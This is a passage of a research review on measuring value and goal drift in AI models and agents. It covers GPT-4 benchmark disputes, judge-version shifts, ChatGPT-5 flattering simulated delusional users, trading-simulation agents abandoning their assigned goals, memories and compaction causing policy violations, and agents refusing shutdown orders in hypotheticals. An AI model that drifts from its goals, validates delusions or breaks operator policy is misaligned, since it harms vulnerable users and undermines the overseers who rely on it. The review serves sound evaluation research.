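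A little algebra shows how much a default guess can do. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability q. On a test where a share π of the numbers are prime, its expected accuracy is

πq + (1 − π)(1 − q).

Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability q, whatever the number. If every number tested is prime, accuracy equals q, so a change in the model's default answer could produce the entire fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. If every number is composite, the same change would raise accuracy from 2.4% to 97.6%. With equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy would be 50% for any q. Similarly, if "yes" is always the aligned answer on a value questionnaire, a change in the model's default answer can look like a change in its values.

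Chen and colleagues revised the paper, adding 500 composites and reporting some results under a second prompt or scoring rule:

| GPT-4's task | Prompt or scoring rule | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | step-by-step reasoning requested | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites | step-by-step reasoning requested | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites | yes or no requested | 59.6% | 51.0% |
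| Counting "happy" numbers | step-by-step reasoning requested | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | no request for reasoning | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Writing code | reply run exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code | text around the code removed first | 52% | 70% |

The fall on the mixed set is 33 points, about a third of the original figure. Still, if both versions had only been guessing, both should have scored about 50%, but the March version scored 84%.

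The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor used the same range but excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites pass this filter, while about two thirds are even or end in 5. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, its overall score implies that it also recognised about 70% of the composites, close to the share identifiable from the last digit. It could apparently distinguish easy composites from primes, but not hard composites. Either set is reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 lost any ability.

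The size of the fall also depended on the prompt. It asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the March version's replies to the prime questions averaged 638 characters. The June version's averaged about four, just enough for the answer. When the prompt asked only for yes or no, the fall shrank from 33 points to 9. In the counting task, a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1 (13 leads to 10 and then to 1). On this task, GPT-4's score fell 48 points when the prompt asked for reasoning and rose 5 when it didn't, although with 500 questions the 5-point rise could be chance.

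Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the reasoning was missing from the later replies, but they doubted that the March replies had contained real reasoning. The March version would list a number's possible divisors and then call it prime without trying any of them. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March replies and thought the logic was mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. The two groups disagreed partly about what should count as checking a number, which Narayanan and Kapoor granted is unclear.

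In the dispute over code, the June version had started wrapping its programs in markers used to format code on web pages, and the testing site could not run programs that contained them. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 18 points higher than the March one. With only 50 problems, that gain is about 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, while the original 42-point fall is about five. Chen and colleagues still counted the markers as a failure because the prompt had asked for code only. That is a fair way to judge instruction following, but it is weak evidence about programming ability.

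Other, less noticed results in the revised paper have the same weakness. In one test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, mainly because the June version capitalised the first letter of the answer. In another, GPT-4 answered questions through a program that searched Wikipedia, and its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In the March example that Chen and colleagues describe, the model found the right answer but did not give it in the format the program required, so the program returned an error. Part of the increase may therefore have come from better formatting.

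Some of the evidence doesn't depend on such rules. People labelled the replies to 100 sensitive questions, and GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June. It also gave opinions less often, answering 97.6% of 1,506 survey questions in March (the match with the prime figure is a coincidence) and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of the survey questions, but 27% of its opinions changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Kaplan calls these reruns the closest published counterpart to his null test, and they make it very hard to attribute the 27% to chance.

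Narayanan and Kapoor did not deny that behavior had changed. They distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and costly initial training, from behavior, which providers regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. They objected to interpreting a change in behavior as a loss of capability, an interpretation that depended on the test set and the scoring rule.

The distinction helps drift studies only a little, because they measure behavior. A new default answer to questions about shutdown may be the change a team is looking for, or it may come from a new tendency to say yes that is unrelated to shutdown. Discarding refusals would also leave a team comparing GPT-4's opinions on about 1,470 questions in March with its opinions on about 330 in June.

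### When the provider upgrades the judge

Chen and colleagues scored most of their tasks with the same fixed rules for both versions, but a judge can change too. To isolate that effect, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same pool of machine learning research proposals. The proposals came from real conference submissions and had soundness scores from human reviewers. Two of the upgrades, Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, kept the model's size, while the third, Gemma 3 to 4, was a new generation and slightly larger. Zhang and Yang fixed the model weights, prompts and sampling settings, so any systematic difference in scores had to come from the judge.

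They describe a judge version v as a function that turns an answer x into a score:

s(x) = g( w · z(x) + b ).

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of x on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w gives the weight on each criterion. The constant b is added to the weighted sum, and the increasing function g converts the total into a point on the scale. An upgrade can change b, w or g. If only b changes, the origin of the scale moves but the answers stay in the same order. If w changes, some answers can overtake others. If g flattens, the judge loses resolution because it gives nearly every answer the same score.

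| Judge upgrade | Average shift on the pool (standard deviations) | Gap between sound and flawed proposals, old → new (standard deviations) | Rank correlation, old with new | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

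Qwen's upgrade mostly moved the origin of its scoring scale. The new version was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient on both the pool and 48 reference proposals, and it was more lenient toward weak, middling and strong proposals alike. It was also better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, so a team would have had good reason to adopt it.

In a drift study, such an upgrade would make the agent appear to have improved uniformly. For the earlier hypothetical agent (average score 55, standard deviation 15, cutoff 30), the measured misalignment rate would fall by about half, from 4.8% to 2.3%. A uniform shift is the easiest failure to repair because the team can estimate and subtract it. For Qwen, this repair corrects only the average score. A linear conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation across proposals in the gap between the two scores.

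**Changed order.** When Zhang and Yang divided the proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores, the new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. Checking only the average score would have missed this, because it hardly changed across the pool. No conversion formula can correct for a change of order, because two answers with the same old score can deserve different new ones.

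If these shifts were applied to the thirds of the invented agent's scores, the average would move by less than a point. But the weakest answers would lose 12 points each, so every answer that had scored below 42 would now score below 30, and the misalignment rate would rise from 4.8% to about 19%. To the team, the agent would appear to behave as well as before on average but give many more bad answers, which is a plausible way for a real agent to go wrong.

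An agent's priorities can also seem to change because a new judge ranks answers in a different order. Suppose the new judge gives more weight to candour and less to courtesy. It scores blunt answers higher and evasive ones lower, so an agent whose answers vary in both candour and courtesy seems to have become more honest and less considerate of people's feelings.

The new version of Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the reference set. Its average score had become more lenient, but Zhang and Yang warn against interpreting that shift because the scores no longer carried much information. If a team had used the judge to pick the best 30% of proposals, switching versions would have changed 59% of its picks, compared with 70% if it had chosen at random.

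Rerunning an unchanged judge also replaces part of the selected set, so the upgrade accounts for only some of Mistral's 59% turnover. Zhang and Yang estimate that upgrading added 14 percentage points to the turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. About 45 of Mistral's 59 points would therefore have appeared anyway. By this measure, Gemma's upgrade changed the selection most, although Mistral's 59% figure is more striking.

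The failure was hard to see from the judge's written output. All 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked contained a readable score, and the explanations were specific to each proposal. When they asked the new version to list defects without scoring, its lists separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old version's had. The problem was in turning an assessment into a number, and it depended partly on the prompt's wording. An equivalent phrasing raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still at least 42% below the old version's.

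In a drift study with such a judge, the agent would appear to have become remarkably consistent. If the judge's most common score lay above the cutoff, the measured misalignment rate could hardly exceed 7%, and most real drift in later waves would go undetected. Moving the cutoff above that score would raise the rate by 93 percentage points. The confidence interval around the average score would also shrink, because scores that barely vary have a small standard error, so the study would look more precise while missing most real drift.

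Any of these changes could have occurred because the newer judge knows more. Zhang and Yang tested this on Qwen and Gemma by giving the old and new versions the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the results ruled out a narrowing of 0.14 or more. Irrelevant facts in the same layout narrowed the gap about as much. However, a language model had extracted the facts, and they covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had confirmed, so facts chosen by an expert might have narrowed the gap more.

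A team also cannot correct for a change of judge by assuming that newer judges are stricter, because two of the three open models became more lenient. In a check on commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the pool, and the two versions placed 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the acceptance boundary. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model on the reference proposals.

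Three upgrades are too few to show how often each failure happens, and research proposals are very different from questions about shutdown. The same upgrade can also fail differently on different material. On 48 pieces of code for review, the new Mistral was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but still distinguished good code from bad. A team that grades values would have to test its judge on the kind of answers it grades, for example by having the old and new versions score the same set of answers.

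### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest changes found under an unchanged model name. In each 20-turn conversation, another language model, Kimi K2, played a user who showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. Graders counted positive behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

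For the first wave, they used mid-August 2025 results that co-author Sam Paech had published in his benchmark, SpiralBench. They ran the second wave themselves in early October. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By October, positive behavior exceeded negative by a factor of the same order of magnitude.

Both waves used the same 14 opening prompts, the same kind of simulated user, the same API name for the model (the name programs use to request it) and grades from GPT-5. But OpenAI provides that name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", so that outsiders can test the model currently in ChatGPT, which means the model behind it could change between waves. The conversations also differed. The simulated user responds to what the model has just written, so a small difference in an early reply can change the later turns.

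ChatGPT-4o stayed at about the same level across the same two waves, which is the best evidence that the measurement didn't produce the reversal. If Kimi K2 had begun to play a calmer user, or the judge had become more generous to every model, ChatGPT-4o's results should have changed too. A measurement error would have to affect ChatGPT-5 alone. That is possible if the judge reacted to a new style in ChatGPT-5's answers, and both come from the same company.

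An error of that kind would have to be very large to explain a tenfold change. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, and Kirgis and colleagues found that their main results held whether people or GPT-5 did the grading, so the October rate doesn't depend on GPT-5's grades alone. But the assistants agreed only moderately with each other, with a correlation of 0.52 for overall positive and negative behavior, and only GPT-5 graded the August conversations. One of the two rates is also close to zero, so a small error in it could greatly exaggerate the ratio. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size.

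Measurement error is unlikely to explain the reversal, but value drift is not the only other possible explanation. OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed its instructions, and two waves are too few to establish whether the new behavior lasted. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. ChatGPT-4o's stability over the same two months suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

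Their study also found different results in the API and the ordinary chat window. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the chat window. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation says both give access to the same model. A team that used the API in one wave and the chat window in the next would have measured a large false improvement in ChatGPT-4o and a false decline in ChatGPT-5.

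*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a smaller change under tighter control. The researchers used a model identifier that should always refer to the same version, switched off the model's reasoning and repeated their moral questions over seven weeks. One component of the model's yes-no bias halved, while a related component was unchanged to three decimal places. A general fault in the set-up would probably have affected both. When the researchers sent Claude models identical prompts two to four weeks apart, 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers agreed. A similar check on a GPT model after only a few days found 85.6% agreement, so a level of disagreement that is normal for one model may be unusual for another. The researchers call the change in bias behavioral drift and leave its cause open, since a provider can alter how it runs a model without announcing it.

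### Moral values across model editions

Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan lists the study with those of Chen and Kirgis as observations of drift from outside the model, and criticizes them all for not stating the smallest change each could reliably detect.

Unlike the ChatGPT-5 case, a comparison between editions is openly a comparison of different models, so some change is expected, and the result describes a product line more than an agent. Researchers can keep the questions, answer options and scoring the same, but editions may still differ in how they react to them, such as how readily they pick the first option or the middle of a scale.

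In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and sanctity, in several languages. Care scored fairly high in most languages, but the other scores varied a good deal. In Hindi, for example, sanctity stood out above the rest. The researchers declined to treat the answers as direct evidence of the models' internal moral orientations. If translating a questionnaire can give one model several moral profiles, a modest difference between two versions of a model is weak evidence that their values differ.

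Differences in measurement could therefore explain small shifts like those Naser traced. They are a less plausible explanation for a large shift that keeps its direction across several prompt wordings and exceeds the difference between two tests of the same model version. Without that repeat test as a baseline, readers cannot tell which kind of shift a result shows.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) and averaged the absolute change from each generation to the next. This average would be above zero even if no model had changed, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. With 200 questions per test and a true rate of 50%, for example, the average difference from chance alone is about 4 percentage points. Fan and colleagues therefore calculated the average they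 would expect without drift, and the observed changes were well above it.

*The Moving Target* also addresses the choice of specification. It used three prompt templates for each of its five benchmarks, for 180 evaluations in all, and the result held under stricter scoring and when the researchers left out any one benchmark or model line. The benchmarks measured trustworthiness, not moral values, so the result cannot confirm Naser's. It does show that differences between editions can be larger than the noise, and that researchers can check this with open models, whose older editions can still be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, after which nobody could run new tests on them.

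## Experiments on drift in agents with long contexts or memory

Researchers can give a chat model the same questionnaire in March and in June, but an agent at work rarely receives the same prompt twice. At every step, its software sends the model the original instructions, any stored memories and a growing record of the work so far. After a long job, tens of thousands of tokens of old tool results and the agent's own replies may separate the goal from the latest message. If the agent now behaves differently, a plot of behavior against time can't separate the effects of elapsed time, prompt length, layout and the order of the contents, because all four have changed together.

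When the record outgrows the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the software often has a model replace it with a summary. This step, called compaction, rewords the prompt and can drop parts of it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had set 269 constraints before a compaction. About 81% of the constraints survived. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Drift studies mostly concern rules about conduct, which these summaries lost about six times as often as requirements for what to build. A judge decided which constraints had survived, so the rates include some judge error.

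The compaction prompt is another choice. Among the prompts in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Anthropic's calls for the current state, next steps and lessons learned, while the coding agent Pi's requires seven fixed sections, including one for constraints and preferences. A team that changed this prompt between waves could delete a rule from the agent's instructions without noticing. Each further summary also rewords the text again, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* illustrates how repeated summarisation can change the strength of a stored preference.

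The timing of measurements also affects how much drift a study finds. In the conversations that *Drift No More?* (2025) studied, departures from the user's original instructions levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which they settled. A team that took its first measurement after this point would find no drift, even if measuring from the first turn might have shown a good deal.

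To separate the effects of time and format, researchers have to change one while holding the other constant, for instance by giving a new agent a long prompt or by clearing an old agent's record. Three experiments do this to different degrees.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had a model manage the portfolio of a simulated fund. The system prompt gave the model one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received a budget and growth forecasts and could use tools to look up emissions and to buy and sell shares. The fast-growing companies were heavy emitters, so the agent could not serve both goals.

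In one setting, messages pushed the agent toward the other goal for 30 steps, but none told it to change its goal. Investors complained by email, news articles praised competitors, and colleagues interrupted with unrelated technical questions. Once an agent had started to buy the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the new direction, so two agents that differed slightly at first could see different prompts later.

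The researchers scored trades. For each run, they divided the money invested in stocks that suited the goal by the money available, which gives a ratio φ. The score for drift through action is

max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test),

where the baseline is a run of the same model without pressure, starting from only its system prompt and no holdings. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Money left unspent counts against the agent. The published scores average 20 pairs of runs.

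The scores came from a formula, so a judge's preference for a writing style could not have produced the result, though the choice of baseline could have produced part of it. The researchers used a weak system prompt, which only stated the goal, and a strong one, which called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to spend its whole budget accordingly. Under the weak prompt, the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The strong prompt nearly eliminated the drift.

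But every baseline run used the strong prompt. A score for the weak prompt therefore compares two runs that differ in both pressure and wording:

φ(strong, calm) − φ(weak, pressure) = [φ(strong, calm) − φ(weak, calm)] + [φ(weak, calm) − φ(weak, pressure)].

The second bracket is the effect of pressure, and the first is an ordinary prompt effect. Even without pressure, an agent might keep some cash or spread its purchases because nobody had told it to spend everything on one goal. Calm runs with the weak prompt would show how much of the 0.93 came from the prompt effect.

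Replacing negative differences with zeros before averaging also makes noise look like drift. If φ varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and pressure had no effect, the expected score would be about 0.03 instead of 0. Scores close to zero are therefore hard to interpret, but noise of this size cannot explain a score of 0.5.

A harder setting tested whether an agent's own history could cause drift. The agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, for 2 to 64 quarters, and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. The longest first phase filled about 91,000 tokens on average. Over the next ten quarters, the researchers scored purchases as before, but always using the strong prompt. They also scored drift through inaction, measured as how much more of the final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks than in the baseline. All four models drifted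 more after longer first phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift increased only slightly and came from failing to sell, as its action score was zero in all 240 runs.

Length, elapsed time and the number of past trades all rise together, so the researchers replaced or removed parts of the history to separate their effects. To test length, they swapped the first phase for a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for every model, except on Haiku's inaction score. To test the holdings, they kept the portfolio and the system prompt but emptied the rest of the context. Drift then no longer rose significantly with the length of the first phase. The record of earlier trades seems to have caused the trend, since neither length nor holdings alone reproduced it.

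Layout is harder to rule out, because one long message is formatted very differently from dozens of turns. Another test came closer to the original layout by keeping the user's messages and replacing the agent's replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which the researchers attributed to agents copying patterns in their context. But an agent that copies nonsense calls no tools and buys nothing, and the formula gives it the maximum drift score. The test may therefore have measured whether the agent could still function more than whether its goal had changed. The scores tended to correlate with those from the original setting, but with five phase lengths per model, only one of the six correlations passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

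The experiment as a whole varied the goal, the strength of the prompt, the pressure and the history, but kept the model versions and the formula fixed. It used one simulated fund with one style of message. In the switching tests, all 20 runs for a model continued from a single first phase, so the spread of their results does not show how much a different history would have changed the outcome.

### Drift inherited from another model

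In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in the same simulation with an even more explicit prompt. Over 30 quarters of pressure to cut emissions, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to their profit goal, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini still drifted, so the new prompt alone does not explain the improvement.

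The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

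Menon and colleagues changed the score so that an agent could recover from a temporary lapse:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total. For a fully invested agent, this equals the share of its money in the wrong stocks. An agent that has bought nothing scores 0.5, whereas the earlier formula would give it a score close to 1 if its baseline run had invested nearly everything.

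The new score also counts inherited stocks against a successor. In the hardest test, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 42 quarters before handing over. The first 32 were a temporary phase, and in the last ten it should have switched to pursuing profit. Most successors put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the ones they had inherited. Suppose every quarter brought the same budget, prices never moved and GPT-4o mini had bought only the wrong stocks. After ten quarters, a successor that invested all its new money correctly and sold nothing would still get 42/52, or 0.81, on the new score, but 0 on Arike and colleagues' action score.

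Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because the prompt told agents to reallocate money they had already invested. But in one transcript, Qwen3-235B named two holdings as prime candidates for sale and kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. This looks more like a misunderstanding of what it was allowed to do than a new goal. When the researchers removed the sentence about existing investments from the pressure test, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. Most other models did about as well or slightly worse without that sentence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally better.

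They also tested agents on their own records. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. They counted a run as a successful switch if its average drift from the old goal exceeded 0.8 over the next ten quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not. Claude switched well with reasoning on, so the reasoning setting clearly affects the results. The 0.8 cutoff hardly affects them, because nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely.

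Recovery was easier in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The researchers suspect that the simpler task helped. Another possible reason is that up to four patients leave the queue at each step, so inherited mistakes disappear on their own, while a bad stock stays until the agent sells it. Departing from instructions is also not the same as value drift, since an agent that moves a dying patient ahead of an insured one may be acting on a value it has held all along.

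Across these tests, the researchers varied the model, prompt, history and environment but kept each environment's scoring rule fixed. An important gap in the takeover tests is that successors inherited GPT-4o mini's bad trades and writing style together, and the pressure test used a single record. Giving successors an equally long GPT-4o mini record without drift would show whether they were following the trades or the style.

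### Neutral and biased memories

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built that kind of control into a study of stored memories. They wrote 105 professional tasks, each requiring one tool call with several settings, and ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no memories about the user's habits. In the neutral condition, it had five or six mundane facts, such as how the user takes his coffee. In the biased condition, it had five or six episodes from the user's private life that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. None of these memories was relevant to the task. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels should not affect whether the agent chooses a quick or a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalog.

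Fixed rules ranked the values of each critical setting from worst to best. In each of five trials, a program compared the call made with memories with a call made without them and calculated

r = settings that got worse / all critical settings.

In one catalog trial, the biased agent lowered validation from comprehensive to quick and duplicate detection from deep to fuzzy, but left the rollback snapshot on, so r was 2/3. The researchers define drift as r under biased memories minus r under neutral ones. Across eight models, r ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones.

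The neutral condition makes it unlikely that just any added text would have had this effect. It also provides a baseline for noise, which alone gives a rate above zero because the formula, like the one for trades, counts only changes for the worse. A null test on calls without memories would show how much of the neutral rate is noise.

The neutral memories were supposed to match the biased ones in structure, length and detail, but in a published example about fraud screening, the six biased memories total about 300 words and the six neutral ones about 130. Length probably does not explain the drift, because a small share of biased memories was enough to produce nearly the full effect. The researchers also reassigned the biased memories to other tasks that shared the same trait but none of the vocabulary. Drift fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 in GPT-5.4, although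 the memories came from the same pool. Drift in GPT-5.4 therefore depended heavily on how closely the memories matched the task, including shared words such as "lean".

The biased memories also express strong opinions, while the neutral ones mostly describe routines. Memories expressing strong opinions on an unrelated subject would be a closer control. Memories of an unusually careful user would be too, but the formula could not show an agent becoming more careful because it counts every improvement as zero.

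Dabas and colleagues held the task, tool and scoring rules fixed and varied the model, the memories and the software that stored them. They had a language model revise each scenario up to three times, guided by a judge, to increase drift in GPT-5.2, and they kept the version with the highest score. They did not use the other models in this selection, and most of those models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so chance results from GPT-5.2 cannot explain the result. But because the scenarios were selected for large effects, the rates show how much drift memories can cause and don't measure how often it happens. Each test was a single call, so the study compares memory conditions and does not track how an agent changes over time.

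*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a similar control, a memory about a houseplant, when testing how memories affect the news outlets that agents cite. The houseplant memory produced no detectable change in any of five outcomes across six models, though some intervals allow for shifts of up to about 7 percentage points. Three effects of substantive memories were 35 to 37 points when measured against the houseplant memory. The choice of baseline still changed one conclusion. A memory that the user was a Democrat had an inconclusive effect compared with no memory, but moved citations to the left compared with the houseplant memory.

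Copying an agent partway through a task gives a still cleaner comparison. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), one copy kept its memory, one received a blank memory, and one received a memory of the same length from another task. Success fell by 14.1 points with the blank memory and 11.5 with the swapped one. Elapsed time doesn't explain the loss, because the copies shared the same history, settings and remaining budget. Nor does the presence of some memory, because the copy with the swapped memory also did worse. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) replaces single sentences in an agent's summary in the same way, using dull filler of about the same word count.

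Without length-matched filler as a control, an effect of position can look like an effect of content. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), changing only a memory's position altered 10% of the labels for whether it helped or hurt, and the researchers note that they ran no such control. Format can also change the size of an effect. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compared four memory formats in web tasks. All four moved behavior in the same direction, but more structured formats made both the helpful and the harmful effects larger. Software that gave an agent's notes more structure over time could therefore make a constant influence look like growing drift.

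### Whether a change caused by layout is drift

Suppose an agent's software starts to store memories in a table instead of in sentences. The facts are the same, but the agent now accepts fewer shutdown orders. On one view, this is measurement error, because an agent's values are whatever stays the same when the same information is presented differently. Layout is then part of the test setup, like the order of answer options. On this view, researchers can check whether the agent's values changed by putting the same memories back into the old layout. If the old behavior returns, the values had not changed. Giving the new layout to a copy of the agent with its early memories should also produce the change immediately.

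On the other view, the drift is real, because the agent is the whole system of model, memory and software. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes the external memory store as becoming "part of the agent's behavior". An operator whose shutdown order fails has the same problem whatever the cause. On this view, drift counts as real if the change appears in the agent's ordinary work, across different tasks and wordings, and lasts as long as the new layout does.

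Crossing layout with memory content would inform both views. Invented refusal rates show how:

| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Early memories | 5% | 11% |
| Late memories | 6% | 12% |

A team that compared only the early agent in the old layout with the late agent in the new one would report a 7-point rise in refusals, with six points due to the layout and one to the memories. If the researchers' test software introduced the table, the six points are measurement error, because the deployed agent never sees the table. If the agent's own software introduced it, the deployed agent does refuse more often, but it would still be misleading to blame the model's values, since restoring the old layout would reverse most of the increase.

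A change in an agent's behaviour can be real even if restoring missing context reverses it. In *Governance Decay* (2026), no model broke an organisation's policy while the policy was in its context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall and as high as 59% for two models. The researchers then varied which model wrote the summary and which model acted on it. Every agent broke the policy in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM wrote the summary, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude did, though these rates are rough because each combination had only 15 runs. When GLM acted on a summary that left out the policy, it violated the policy 60% of the time, and restoring the text brought the rate back to zero. The missing text had led to real violations, but apparently without changing GLM's willingness to follow the policy.

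A change that persists after an agent's original setup is restored is not necessarily value drift either. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's two-sentence description of itself, let it build up 50 memories and then restored the original description. Its answers stayed almost as far from the control answers as they had been before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, but the paper also suggests that the way the change was measured could explain the result, and it proposes clearing the memories as well to find out. The control scored zero by construction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the unchanged agent's answers would have differed between two runs. Such differences can be large. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o mini identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7 and found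 an average word overlap between replies of 0.52, where 1 means the same set of words. Rewording the prompts lowered the overlap only to 0.44.

No published study appears to have traced a reported case of agent drift entirely to format or to the judge. *Governance Decay* comes close, but its summaries removed a rule, so they changed the information the agent had and not just its format. The claim that format or judging could explain a whole finding therefore rests on the size of their effects in simpler tests and on similar cases outside agent research, such as GPT-4's apparent collapse on a test that contained only prime numbers. Among the agent experiments, the closest example is GPT-5-mini, whose recovery in the trading simulation depended on one sentence in the prompt. That sentence also made the task clearer, so this case shows the effect of an ambiguous instruction as much as the effect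 of wording.

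## Studies that run many specifications at once

Most of the experiments above varied one or two choices and held the rest fixed. They show how far a single choice can move a result, but some choices matter only in combination. For instance, a judge's penalty for bullet points affects scores only when the prompt format produces them. A multiverse analysis covers such combinations by running every specification in a stated set.

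Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced the method under the name "multiverse analysis" in 2016. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman write in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that it began as a critique of one study, which had linked women's fertility and relationship status to their political attitudes. Steegen and colleagues used the original researchers' earlier papers as a guide to what those researchers might plausibly have done differently, and presented 120 to 210 specifications. Later multiverse analyses have included thousands and even billions.

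### From a list of choices to a joint test

A team starts by listing its choices and the options it could defend for each. For the shutdown question, these options produced 144 specifications. The team then removes combinations that make no sense and runs the rest.

The team can cover all 144 specifications with only 12 sets of answers per wave, because only the two wordings, three prompt formats and two temperatures affect what the agent writes (2 × 3 × 2 = 12). Three judges grade each set, which makes 36 rounds of grading per wave. Applying the two refusal rules and two cutoffs takes only arithmetic on the stored grades.

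Next, the team sorts the estimates by size. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed this into the specification curve, a plot with two parts. The upper part shows every estimate with its confidence interval, from lowest to highest. The lower part marks the options behind each estimate, so a reader can see whether, say, all the high ones share a judge. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents fitted 4,392 specifications to international survey data on immigration and welfare. The lower part of that plot has seven rows, for choices such as the statistical method and the sample of countries. Some estimates were positive and others negative. No single choice separated the two groups, so the sign depended on the combination of choices.

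A curve alone doesn't establish an effect. Suppose 40 of the 144 specifications show a significant rise in refusals. If the agent had not changed, about seven would show one on average. But the specifications share answers, so false positives tend to cluster. Most samples would produce very few, and an unlucky one could produce dozens.

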